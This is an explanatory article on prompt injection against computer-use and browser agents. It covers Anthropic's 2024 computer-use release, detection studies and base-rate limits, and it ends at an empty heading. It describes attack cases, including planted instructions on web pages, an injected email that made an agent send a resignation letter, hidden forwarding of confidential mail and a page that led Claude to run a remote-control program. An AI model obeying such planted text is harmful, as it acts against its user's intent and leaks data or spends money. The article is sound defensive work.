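# Prompt injection against AI agents that operate computers

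## How AI agents operate a computer, and what prompt injection is

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software as a person does, by reading the screen, clicking and typing. A browser agent is a computer-use agent that works only inside a web browser. People use both for chores such as answering email, comparing prices or planning a trip. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in an AI model's input so that the model overrides its directions or acts against its user's intent. With a computer-use agent, the attacker usually plants them in a web page, an email or a document that the agent will open.

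### The agent loop

The core of such an agent is a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The models that run agents also accept images. At each step the model receives one input and returns one output, and that input has to contain all the information about the task that the model needs.

Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, a paper on detecting attacks from screenshots, describe what goes in. There is a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing directions, and the user's request; together they form the prompt $p$. There is the history $h_t$, the screenshots and actions from every step before step $t$. And there is the latest screenshot, $x_t$. The model, written $\pi$, turns all of this into the next action:

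$$a_t = \pi(p, h_t, x_t)$$

The action depends on everything inside the brackets, so a change to the screenshot can change what the agent does even when the developer's directions and the user's request stay the same.

The model operates a computer by requesting actions that a separate program carries out. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for developers who run the company's Claude models this way, describes the process. The developer's program sends Claude the user's request and a set of tools (17 in the August 2026 version), including ones for taking a screenshot, left-clicking, typing and zooming. Claude replies with the name of a tool and its settings, such as a left click at certain pixel coordinates. The program carries out the action, usually on an isolated virtual machine, and sends back the result. If Claude asked for a screenshot, the result is a picture of the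 screen. Claude examines the picture and requests another action. This exchange, which Anthropic calls the agent loop, repeats without input from the user until Claude returns a written answer instead of an action.

Claude can also request several actions in one reply, such as a click, some typing and then a screenshot, and the program runs them in order. This saves time, but it lets an agent complete a multistep operation between screenshots. Anthropic therefore tells developers who want a human to approve important actions to put the check before each action, because a check on each reply could come too late.

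An agent may read more than the pixels on a screen. Anthropic offers a separate browser tool that reads and acts on the web page itself, without needing a full desktop. Web pages are written in HTML, code that the browser turns into a tree of elements called the DOM. Many browser agents work from that code or a simplified version of it. Some also read accessibility labels, the short descriptions that web developers attach to buttons and pictures for blind users' screen readers. Claude typically has a text editor and a command line as well as a mouse and keyboard, so it also reads files and program output. An agent that reads page code can take in words that its user would never see on the screen. An agent that works from screenshots alone misses those words, but it reads text inside images, which a tool that inspects only the code would overlook.

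### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the user of an AI system types instructions that override the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in material that the agent reads during a task, and someone other than the user wrote them. Most prompt injection research on computer-use agents concerns the indirect form. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) uses "prompt injection" only for the indirect form, in which the attacker is a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, and compares it to phishing emails.

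The direct form was discovered first. In September 2022, Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, was told to translate a text from English to French. The text contained a command to ignore those directions and output a taunt, and GPT-3 output the taunt, even after Goodside added a warning to the directions that the text might contain such tricks. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). He took it from SQL injection, an old weakness of programs that use databases. Such a program builds a database command by pasting a visitor's entry, such as a username, into a line of code. If the visitor enters code instead of a name, the database runs it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the entry separately. Willison hoped the same fix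 would work for language models, but had largely given up on it by April 2023 because of how the models handle text.

A public demonstration followed within days. A recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to any post about remote work, and Twitter users soon got it to post its hidden instructions and a threat against the president.

Others had noticed the flaw earlier. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company privately reported it to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and did not disclose it publicly until that September. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, credits Jon Cefalu with that report and Goodside with making the problem public. The name was also older than Willison's post. He later credited a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who had used it on 13 May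 2022.

In all these cases the attacker was the user. By early 2023, however, companies were connecting language models to search engines, email and documents, so a model's input now included text that its user had neither written nor seen. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker could steer someone else's model by placing instructions in text that the model would retrieve. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools, and on test applications that they built on GPT-4. In the Edge browser, Bing Chat could read the page the user had open, and text on that page that the user could not see was enough to steer the model. They named the attack indirect prompt injection, and compared letting a model process untrusted text to letting a computer run a stranger's program. They also found that an attacker might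 not have to specify every step, because a model given only a goal could work out some of the steps itself.

### A meeting-room example

Suppose an employee asks a browser agent to book a meeting room for six people on Thursday at two o'clock. The agent opens the company's booking site. The first screenshot shows a calendar, and the agent clicks on Thursday. The second shows the free rooms, and the agent picks one that seats eight. The third shows that room's page, which has a booking button and a description that any employee can edit. Somebody has added a sentence to the description asking AI assistants to open the canteen's lunch menu.

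The agent has good reason to read the description, since it might include a notice that the room is closed for repairs. The model's third input contains the developer's instructions, the employee's request, two earlier screenshots with the clicks that followed them, and the current screenshot, which includes a sentence written by a stranger. An agent that works properly treats that sentence as part of the page, clicks the button, checks that a confirmation appears and tells the employee which room it has booked.

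An agent that fails may drop the task. It opens the lunch menu and continues from the next screenshot, which shows the menu. The employee doesn't get a room, but soon finds out.

The agent may instead add an action to the task. Suppose the sentence is a request for AI assistants to order coffee for the meeting. The agent books the room and orders the coffee, but reports only that the room is booked. The employee has what she asked for, so she has no reason to look further, and the coffee appears on her department's bill at the end of the month.

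In the notation of Du and colleagues, the edited page replaces $x_3$ with $x_3'$ and leaves $p$ and $h_3$ unchanged. The attack succeeds if the model's output falls outside what the user wanted. Under their formula, the third screenshot becomes part of the history at step four, so the sentence remains in the model's input after the agent has left the page. An agent that ignores it at first could still act on it later.

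Both failures appear in the AI companies' own examples, with worse consequences. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test of the agent in Atlas, the company's web browser. An AI model that OpenAI had trained to attack the agent planted an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, sent the resignation and never wrote the reply. In Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, a hypothetical user asks Claude to draft replies to meeting requests. One of the emails contains hidden instructions to forward confidential messages to an outside address before drafting the replies. If the attack works, the user still receives the drafts, after a slightly longer wait.

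### Jailbreaking and deliberate misuse

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, defines a jailbreak in *LLM Jailbreak* as getting a large language model to ignore or circumvent its safety behaviour so that it produces something it ought to withhold. Willison (2024) objected to calling this prompt injection. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes him as saying that prompt injection requires an application to join trusted text to untrusted text. But usage has always varied. Greshake and colleagues counted users' attempts to get round content restrictions as prompt injection, while Willison would call many of those attempts jailbreaks. An attacker can also combine the two by planting text that contains a jailbreak.

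The difference matters in the booking site example because ordering coffee breaks no safety rule, and an agent should do it if its user asks. The request is wrong only because it didn't come from the user, so a model that refuses every dangerous request could still place the order.

Deliberate misuse by the user is a different problem. If the employee tells the agent to book every room in the building for a month in a colleague's name, an agent that complies is following its user's instructions, and nobody has tricked it. If it refuses and she persuades it to comply, she has jailbroken it. Preventing either requires suspicion of the user, whereas defenses against indirect injection protect the user. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) excludes human misuse of AI from its review of 116 papers because that subject has its own literature.

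### Why an injected agent can do more harm than a chatbot

When an injection succeeds against a chatbot that can only talk, the attacker still has to deceive the user. Greshake and colleagues list false summaries, hidden sources, links to fraudulent sites and attempts to coax out personal details, and most of these cause harm only if the user believes the answer or clicks on the link. They already expected worse from assistants that could read and send email on their own. An agent carries out the injected instruction directly, and the user may find out only afterwards.

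The agent also acts as the user. If an employee has logged in to her email and the company's purchasing system, those sites cannot easily distinguish the agent's clicks from hers, and ordinary access controls let them through. Chu observes that a combination of individually authorised actions can harm an agent's users. For example, an email assistant that is allowed to read and send messages needs no other permission to leak a confidential one. Chu also describes how, in agents that keep a memory between sessions, a document read during one task can corrupt that memory and affect an unrelated task weeks later.

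OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* explains that an attacker needs a way to influence the agent, and the agent needs a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. A browser agent can be influenced by the pages, advertisements and messages it reads from strangers, and it can fill in forms, download files and click any button it finds.

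Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, reports that researchers at Meta divide the problem slightly differently. They ask whether an agent handles untrustworthy input, whether it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and whether it can change things or communicate with the outside world. They warn most strongly about agents with all three properties. An agent working in someone's everyday browser has all three almost by default. Willison pointed out that an agent that handles untrustworthy input and can change things can do damage even without access to private data. Meta's Mick Ayzenberg replied that the second property covers every system that matters to the user's security, whether or not it holds private data.

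Most of what researchers know about the danger of prompt injection comes from tests. In November 2025, OpenAI had not yet seen attackers make significant use of it, though it expected them to put serious time and money into the technique.

### Attack success rate

Those tests usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attacks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. Each test scenario combines a user's task, an environment such as a website, and a goal for the attacker. Because researchers often attack the same scenario many times, some studies report the share of attempts that succeeded, and others report the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt did.

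The success rate per attempt can differ widely from the success rate per scenario, which is the share of scenarios where at least one attempt succeeds. If an attacker makes a hundred attempts in each of ten scenarios and ten attempts succeed in total, the rate per attempt is 1%. The rate per scenario is 10% if all ten successes fall in the same scenario, and 100% if there is one in each. A defender who knows only the rate per attempt can't distinguish between these cases.

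The gap matters most with an adaptive attacker, a person or program that revises its attacks after seeing how the agent responds. Anthropic gives the adaptive attacker in its browser tests a hundred attempts at each environment and reports the percentage that succeed among the attacks the model encountered. That percentage also depends on the attacker's goal. If the attacker wants the agent on the booking site to order coffee, and the agent abandons the booking without ordering any, the attack counts as a failure even though the agent has failed its user.

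## Anthropic's warning of October 2024

On 22 October 2024, Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer, a feature available to developers in public beta. The launch announcement, *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), called the feature experimental and encouraged developers to begin with low-risk tasks. Working from screenshots alone, the model completed 14.9% of OSWorld, a collection of ordinary computer tasks, compared with 7.8% for the next-best system and about 72% for people.

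Anthropic warned about prompt injection in a longer post the same day, *Developing a computer use model*. The company's Trust and Safety teams, which look for ways people could abuse or attack its products, had examined the new feature for weaknesses, and the post named one, prompt injection.

### The definition

Anthropic defined prompt injection as a cyberattack in which someone feeds malicious instructions to an AI model, causing it either to override its prior directions or to perform actions that "deviate from the user's original intent".

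The two failures on the booking site match these results. The detour to the lunch menu overrides the agent's directions, and the coffee order is an unintended action, which a definition that mentioned only overridden directions might not cover.

The first result also covers direct injection, in which a user types over the developer's instructions. The model then overrides its directions but does not depart from the user's intent. The second result makes sense only if the attacker is someone other than the user. Anthropic's wording therefore covers both direct and indirect injection, without naming either.

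Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, a technical report that accompanied the release, gives a narrower definition, in which "a malicious user" feeds the model instructions meant to change its intended behaviour. Taken literally, this excludes the stranger who edits a room description. But the next paragraph recommends extra precautions for computer use, including restricting which websites the agent can reach. That restriction would do little to stop a hostile user, so Anthropic evidently had both kinds of attacker in mind.

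Under the post's definition, the planted instructions must also cause the behaviour. While Anthropic's staff were recording demonstrations for the launch, Claude stopped working on a coding task and began looking at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. The staff had not wanted this, but nobody had attacked Claude, so this was not prompt injection. A user who sees an agent leave its task can't tell from the behaviour alone whether it made a mistake or followed planted instructions.

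The word "malicious" narrows the definition further. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use (beta)*, warned more broadly that instructions on web pages or in images might override the user's instructions or cause Claude to make mistakes, whether or not they were meant maliciously. If the room description on the booking site asks visitors to fill in a catering form, its author may have been writing for human colleagues, but an agent that fills in the form makes the same error as one that falls for an attack.

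### Screenshots and the internet

Anthropic was concerned because Claude interprets screenshots from computers connected to the internet and may therefore come across content that includes an attack. During computer-use training, the company had kept the model off the internet for safety reasons and taught it with a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor. Developers in the beta, however, would connect it to websites that anyone could write.

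This reason explains how hostile text reaches the model, but not why the model would obey text that a person reading the same page would usually ignore. A live connection isn't necessary, because a document saved to an offline machine can carry the same instructions.

The warning was hard to reconcile with an assurance from the company. Digital Trends quoted an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that "Humans remain in control by providing specific prompts that direct Claude's actions". That is true only while the user's prompt directs Claude's actions, which is no longer the case when an indirect injection succeeds.

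### The safety-level argument

Anthropic also argued for releasing the feature at that moment. It said that computer use mainly makes it easier for a model to apply its existing skills and does little to increase them. For example, a model that can write a convincing email can now open the mail program and send it. Anthropic therefore worried more about present-day harms than future ones, and it checked this judgment against its Responsible Scaling Policy.

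The policy, which dates from September 2023, is a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The measures are grouped into AI Safety Levels, which Anthropic modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Under the revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect a week before the release, Level 2 was the baseline for all Anthropic's models. It required the company to publish model cards, enforce a usage policy, train its models to refuse harmful requests, detect misuse automatically and give outsiders a way to report vulnerabilities. It also required security good enough to stop most opportunistic attackers, mainly to protect the models from theft.

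A model would need Level 3's stronger protections if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would also need them if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher or dramatically speed up AI development. The policy also listed sophisticated cyberattacks as an ability to watch, but set no threshold for them.

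In the addendum, Anthropic explained why the ability to use a computer did not bring Claude close to any of these. A model without the necessary scientific knowledge would not become much more dangerous by learning to use a mouse and keyboard. Automating research depends on software engineering, which the company tested separately and which doesn't require a model to look at a screen. Computer use might help novices run hacking scripts, but Anthropic thought that anyone who needed such help probably lacked the knowledge to pose an extreme threat. It concluded that the upgraded model should stay at Level 2.

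These tests measure what a person could do with Claude's help, or what Claude could do by itself, not how easily a stranger could take over an agent that is working for someone else. A model could fall far short of both thresholds and still follow any instructions it finds on a web page, so the Level 2 finding is not evidence of resistance to prompt injection, and Anthropic did not present it as such. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, introducing version 3.0 in February 2026 and reaching version 3.4 by July.

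Future models might need Safety Level 3 or 4 protections, and computer use might make their risks worse. Anthropic judged it better to introduce the feature while its models needed only Level 2 than to wait until they were far more dangerous. That way, it could begin dealing with safety problems "before the stakes are too high".

That reasoning is sound for catastrophic risks if lessons from a weak model apply to a strong one. It is less convincing for prompt injection, where the stakes depend heavily on what the user has connected the agent to. A mediocre agent with access to a company's payments system can do expensive damage. Claude's unreliability offered some protection, because an agent that fails at most of its user's tasks will also fail at many of an attacker's. But this protection was weakest against attacks that need only a few easy steps, and it would shrink as the model improved.

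### Deliberate misuse

Anthropic treated misuse by Claude's own users as a separate problem. It reported that its red team had found users could use the feature to create accounts and distribute content in bulk, get round age checks and fill in forms abusively. The company considered none of these risks imminent. It had built classifiers, programs that sort activity into categories, to recognise when someone was using the feature and whether harm was occurring.

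The release came two weeks before a US presidential election, and Anthropic announced measures for it. The company did not think computer use was capable enough, or could operate at a large enough scale, to add much to existing risks, but it said it would monitor requests for election-related activity. It also had systems for nudging Claude away from generating and posting social media content, registering web domains and interacting with government websites. In the documentation, Anthropic told developers that it was limiting Claude's ability to create accounts, share content or impersonate people on social platforms.

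There were few checks on who could use the feature. The AI Agent Index, an MIT database of what developers disclose about their agents, lists no know-your-customer measures or other customer restrictions in its entry *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*.

Some of the measures against misuse would also have hindered prompt injection. If Claude tends to avoid posting on social media, that tendency should hold whether the request comes from its user or from a web page. But the measures covered only activities that Anthropic had thought to discourage, which did not include ordering coffee or forwarding an email.

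### The advice to developers

Willison (2024) explained on launch day, in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*, that Anthropic did not host machines for Claude to control, so anyone running the beta had to supply the computer. Anthropic published a working example that ran inside a container, a sealed-off environment on the developer's own machine. Beyond that, safety depended on how each developer set up the system.

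Anthropic recommended four precautions:

1. Run the agent on a dedicated virtual machine or in a container, with as few privileges as possible.
2. Avoid giving it sensitive data, such as login details.
3. Limit its internet access to a list of approved domains.
4. Ask a human to confirm decisions with real consequences, and anything that requires consent, such as a payment or an agreement to terms of service.

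It also told developers to inform their own users of the risks and obtain their consent.

The third precaution makes the agent less likely to encounter an attack, and the others limit the damage if an attack works. None of them makes the model better at recognising attacks, and each has a drawback, as the booking example shows. The hostile sentence was on the company's own site, which any sensible list of approved domains would include. An agent without the employee's login might be safe but unable to book the room. A virtual machine protects the files on the employee's laptop but has no effect on an order placed through a website. Human confirmation would probably have caught the coffee order, since it cost money, but not the detour to the lunch menu.

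Anthropic has kept all four precautions in its documentation, along with an admission that has barely changed since the launch: "In some circumstances, Claude will follow commands found in content". By 2025, when the documentation covered the Claude 4 models, Anthropic reported that it had also trained the model to resist injections and was running classifiers to detect them. If a classifier flagged a screenshot, it steered Claude to ask the user for confirmation before the next action. Developers could ask to have this turned off, because some ran agents with nobody available to confirm.

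The 2025 documentation also warned that using Claude in applications that require a login increased the danger from prompt injection. The same passage explained how to give Claude a username and password. Anthropic still advised developers to withhold login details, but it evidently knew that many useful tasks required them.

In 2026 the feature left beta on Anthropic's own platform. According to Anthropic's current documentation, classifiers scan whatever the computer-use tools return, including screenshots. When they find a possible injection, they steer Claude to check whether the instruction came from the user before acting on it. The company adds that the original precautions remain important even with the classifiers.

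### What Anthropic left out

The October 2024 documents did not include attack success rates. In the addendum, Anthropic said it had built internal test sets of injection attacks and trained its new models on adversarial interactions. It reported that the models were now better at recognising adversarial prompts from a user and at keeping to the system prompt, but gave no figures for the improvement. The improvement it described was against direct attacks. Keeping to the system prompt may not help an agent on the booking site if the developer's system prompt does not mention coffee.

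The rest of the addendum contains many figures. Anthropic broke down the OSWorld results by type of task and gave a margin of error for each. It even reported that the upgraded Sonnet correctly refused 89.2% of toxic prompts in one test, down from 96.4% for its predecessor, although it also refused fewer harmless ones. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, both examined the new Sonnet before its release, but the addendum contains no injection results from them either.

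A developer needed an attack success rate to decide what the agent could safely do. Letting the agent browse freely, with a human approving payments, might be reasonable if one hostile page in ten thousand succeeded, but would be reckless if one in ten did. Anthropic published such rates only for later models.

Anthropic also did not explain why Claude was vulnerable. Developers could solve the problem by choosing websites carefully if exposure to hostile text were its only cause. But if the model has trouble telling its user's instructions from a stranger's, the problem can occur on any site where strangers can write, including a company's own.

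### Rehberger's demonstration and the case for an early release

Within days of the launch, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a hostile web page could lead Claude to download and run a program that gave him remote control of the test machine. His account, Embrace The Red's *ZombAIs*, calls this "a fundamental design problem" in applications built on language models, and credits Anthropic with being transparent about the risk.

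Willison wrote that the news should surprise nobody who had been paying attention. The attack proved that the warning described a real weakness, and that an agent that failed most OSWorld tasks could still do serious harm. However, one success by a researcher on his own test machine doesn't show how often such attacks would work. The attack also showed the value of a dedicated machine with nothing sensitive on it, because an attacker gains far less from taking over an empty virtual machine than from taking over a laptop with saved passwords.

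Critics objected that Anthropic had released a product with a vulnerability it knew about. On launch day, Sherwood News' *Anthropic’s new Claude AI can control your computer* reported that the company was defending its decision to release the tool before fully understanding how people could misuse it. In January 2025, Landymore's *There’s a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered “Agents”* relayed a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI had delayed its own agent partly because of prompt injection. Some OpenAI employees were reportedly taken aback by what they saw as Anthropic's "laissez faire" attitude. Landymore added that Anthropic had told developers to isolate Claude from sensitive data and "more or less called it a day".

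That last charge is too harsh, because Anthropic had also trained the model to resist injections and recommended several other precautions. But those precautions protected people only if developers followed them. If a developer didn't, customers could lose money or private data, even though the developer might never suffer for it.

Besides the argument about low stakes, Anthropic said it released the beta early to get feedback from developers. Rehberger's work shows that the beta quickly drew outside scrutiny. Real-world harm seems to have been limited at first, since more than a year later OpenAI had still not seen attackers make significant use of prompt injection. Caution elsewhere delayed similar products only briefly. OpenAI released Operator, a browser agent, on 23 January 2025, and Willison (2025), in *Introducing Operator*, found its interface very similar to Anthropic's October demonstration.

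Anthropic's own teams had already found the vulnerability, however, so the company did not need a public release to discover it. It could learn from the beta how developers would deploy the agent and what attackers would try, and those lessons may have informed the classifiers it had added by 2025. It could also have built the classifiers first and released the feature a few months later, when its models would still have been weak and the stakes, by its own reasoning, still low.

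## Why injected instructions are hard to tell from legitimate content

An employee booking the meeting room herself would read the sentence about coffee, see that a stranger had written it for AI assistants, and carry on. Language models are worse at this, partly because of how they process text. But even a model that read as carefully as a person would have some difficulty, because an agent can't always tell from a sentence's wording whether it should act on it.

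### Instructions and data in one channel

The fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over to prompt injection, though Willison's comparison of the two had raised hopes of a similar one. David C explained why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. The article points out that a database handles commands and data differently, so programmers can force it to keep them apart. In a parameterised query, the command contains a blank, and the database treats whatever fills it as a value. Even if a visitor enters a valid database command, the database never runs it.

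A language model has no such blank. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The formula that Du and colleagues use for an agent lists the prompt, the history and the screenshot separately, but the model processes them all together, and any part can affect the prediction. Developers can put markers around outside text, and David C reports that Microsoft found this makes injection harder. But the markers are also tokens, so a model can learn to give them weight but may still ignore them.

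David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs, where a candidate hides an instruction to approve the application. The developer can't make the model ignore the CV, because the score has to depend on it. A summary or an agent's next click is also useful only if the text can affect it, whereas a database can store a username without interpreting it.

### Who wrote the pixels

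In a text-based system, the developer at least knows where each piece of text came from and can label it. A screenshot reaches the model as a single image, with no record of who wrote what. On the booking site, it might show the browser's address bar, the site's own button, a note the employee typed and a description a stranger edited.

The model can use the layout to guess who wrote a piece of text, as people do. Text in a toolbar probably comes from the application, and text in a comment box from a visitor. But someone who controls part of a page can make that part look like something else. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, add that an agent's actions are just as ambiguous, because a click is only a pair of coordinates and may land on an application's toolbar or on an attacker's button.

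Reading the accessibility labels as well doesn't solve this. Seip and colleagues found that the tree of labels can leave out parts of the screen or attach an element to the wrong section. It can also contain text that the user can't see. In *Not an A11y*, Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026) tested this risk on Android phones, where agents rely heavily on such labels. Success rates ranged from 82.2% for one combination of agent software and model to 15.0% for another. The choice of model and software matters a great deal, even when the user's wishes and the screen's contents both reach the model as ordinary language.

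### One sentence, two tasks

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with the line "Send the completed report to the address below." If the user has told the agent to carry out the document's instructions, the agent should send the report. If the user has asked only for a summary of the same document, the agent should treat the line as content to summarise, and an agent that sends the report has obeyed the document's author instead of its user.

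Whether an instruction is legitimate also depends on who sent it. Chang and colleagues describe an email asking for details of a company's stock-market launch, which may be a normal request from a colleague or an attack by an outsider. Even knowing the sender may not be enough, since a colleague can be dishonest and a system can mislabel a source.

A filter that searches for suspicious phrases will therefore flag some legitimate text and miss some injections. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) measured the first kind of mistake in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, when they searched a large archive of the public web for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They found 27,860 matches, but when they checked the context, only 12,075 were instructions meant for AI systems. The rest, more than half, came from pages such as tutorials, software documentation and news articles about prompt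 injection.

Most instructions on a screen look ordinary. They include directions for filling in a form and prompts to restart the computer, and a user may ask an agent to follow a whole manual. An agent that ignored all such text could do very little. In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe that many detectors treat any instruction in outside text as an attack. Such a detector may raise an alarm when a writing assistant uses a grammar checker that recommends shorter sentences.

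Jia and colleagues built a detector that examines the model's attention, the numbers that determine how strongly each token draws on the others. It sorts text into three groups: instructions that conflict with the task, instructions that support it, and text without relevant instructions. It found hostile instructions better than a version with only two groups. But they tested it on text generated by GPT-4o in which the developer's prompt, the user's request and the outside material were already separate, and a screenshot doesn't provide that separation.

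An attacker may not need an instruction. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) considers false claims, such as a lie about a competitor's product that leads an agent to install the wrong one. The paper points out that such a claim contains no instruction for detectors to find, and that the agent may reason correctly from it. If someone edits the room description to say that the room is closed, the agent will sensibly book another. Planting a false claim falls outside the usual definition of prompt injection, but it still gives a stranger some control over the agent.

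### The base-rate problem

Even a very accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms, because most screens are harmless. Suppose that 1 screen in 10,000 is hostile, and that a detector catches 99% of hostile screens but also flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million screens, 100 are hostile, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless screens. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1 in 100. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer:

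$$P(\text{hostile}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.0001\times 0.99}{0.0001\times 0.99+0.9999\times 0.01}\approx 0.0098$$

People tend to expect a much higher figure because they overlook how rare the event is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson worked through the same numbers for a medical test, then applied the reasoning to software that detects computer break-ins. He imagined an office whose computers produced a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. Even software that caught every intrusion could flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records if two-thirds of its alarms were to be real. He thought, based on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, that people would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time.

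For half of the screen detector's alarms to be real, it could flag only about 1 in 10,000 harmless screens, a hundredth of the rate in the example. False alarms also add up over a task. If they occurred independently, a rate of 1% per screen would interrupt about 40% of harmless 50-screen tasks.

The example may overstate how common injections are. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on 9,676 of the 1.2 billion web addresses in their archive sample, or about 1 in 124,000. At that rate, about 1 alarm in 1,250 would be real. The true number of injections is probably higher, because their search would have missed those with unfamiliar wording or inside pictures. On the other hand, about 80% of the injections they found came from the sites' own operators, and some were meant to stop AI systems from using the sites' content. The average rate across the web is also a poor estimate of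 the rate in the inbox of someone an attacker has targeted.

A detector can still be useful if its alarms cause little disruption, for example by triggering a second, slower check instead of interrupting the user. But that check then has to distinguish injected instructions from legitimate content in cases where the detector could not.

### Two attempts at detection

Screenshot detectors so far fall well short of the one in the example. Du and colleagues designed SnapGuard to be fast enough to check each screenshot before the agent acts. It measures how much the contrast between neighbouring pixels varies across the image, because they found malicious images tend to be unusually uniform. It also extracts the text, including faint text on pale backgrounds, and searches for phrases that prompt an action, such as requests for passwords or invitations to follow a link.

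SnapGuard was tested on 948 harmless images and 2,185 malicious ones from eight published attacks. It caught 66% of the malicious images, averaged across the attacks, with a range of 13% to 82% for individual attacks. It wrongly flagged 4% of harmless pictures containing text and 14% of harmless screenshots, an average of 9%. Legitimate websites also contain password prompts and invitations to follow links, which may explain some of the false alarms.

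SnapGuard took 1.81 seconds per image. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that the researchers simply prompted to look for attacks, took 14.5 seconds, caught 55% of attacks and raised no false alarms. SnapGuard scored 0.75 and GPT-4o 0.71 on F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. But about 70% of the test images were malicious, so false alarms had little effect on the score. If 1 screen in 10,000 were hostile, about 1 in 1,400 of SnapGuard's alarms would be real, based on its average results.

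GPT-4o might do much better, but a test with 948 harmless images is too small to tell. A detector that flagged one harmless image in a thousand would have about a 39% chance of raising no false alarms in such a test, yet about 95% of its alarms in use would be false.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, looked for attacks in a model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes from its input before choosing an action. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, on these numbers. If a probe could recognise an attack, a safeguard could stop the agent before it acted.

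SnapGuard's probe had an AUC ("area under the curve") of 0.742. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless example. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and one that always ranks attacks higher has an AUC of 1.

Li and colleagues ran 80 recorded web tasks through Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that reads images. They added an attack to one step of each task, trained the probe on 48 tasks and tested it on 20 others. When the attack was a banner of text drawn over the screenshot, the probe's AUC was 0.998.

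They then replaced the words in the banner with gibberish, keeping its position, colours and font. The probe again separated these screens from clean ones with an AUC of 0.998, but it told the gibberish from the real attacks only about as well as guessing, with an AUC of 0.489. It seemed to have learned to recognise a banner full of text, regardless of what the words meant. That would make it unreliable on real websites, where cookie notices and advertisements are common.

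The probe may have picked up some of the banner's meaning. It distinguished attacks from harmless commands that a website might display with an AUC of 0.718. However, the test used only five harmless commands, and all these figures are uncertain because there were only 20 test tasks. For the gibberish comparison, the plausible range was 0.327 to 0.647.

The tests of attacks hidden in page labels and in the output of the agent's tools had a different flaw. The attacks always added text, so a detector could pass by measuring length. A classifier that used just four numbers, including how much longer the input was than the clean version, scored a perfect 1.000, while the probe scored 0.705 and 0.771.

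Even if the probe's headline result is accurate, most of its alarms would be false when hostile screens are rare. At a setting that caught 95% of the banner attacks, the probe flagged about 0.5% of clean screens. If 1 screen in 10,000 were hostile, about 1 alarm in 54 would be real.

### Ranking the sources of instructions

If the wording doesn't show whether an instruction is legitimate, the model could judge it by its source. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) describes the usual ranking, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank any in third-party content. An agent can use third-party content to do its task, but that content can't authorise it to do something else. On the booking site, the agent may use the description to find out how many people the room seats, but it should not follow an instruction there to order coffee.

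Developers teach this ranking through training. Jia and colleagues report that Wallace and colleagues did this in 2024 by fine-tuning models on examples of conflicting instructions, which made the models more resistant to injection. The agent loses little usefulness, because it can still read everything and adapt to what it finds. But training only makes the model more likely to respect the ranking, so an attacker can keep looking for a case in which it doesn't. If training goes too far, the agent may also ignore instructions it needs, such as a notice on the booking site telling visitors to confirm by email.

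Ranking instructions by source also requires the model to identify who wrote them, and screenshots make this difficult. Seip and colleagues ran ten attacks that they considered hard against two Claude models, with Anthropic's standard safeguards switched on. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every task. Claude Sonnet 5 failed twice, both times because it sent a sales report to someone impersonating a colleague by email. Sending the report was part of the task, so the request looked legitimate except for the address.

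Ten attacks are also too few to show that Opus 5 is safe, because a model that failed to resist 10% of such attacks would still resist ten in a row about a third of the time.

### Planning before reading

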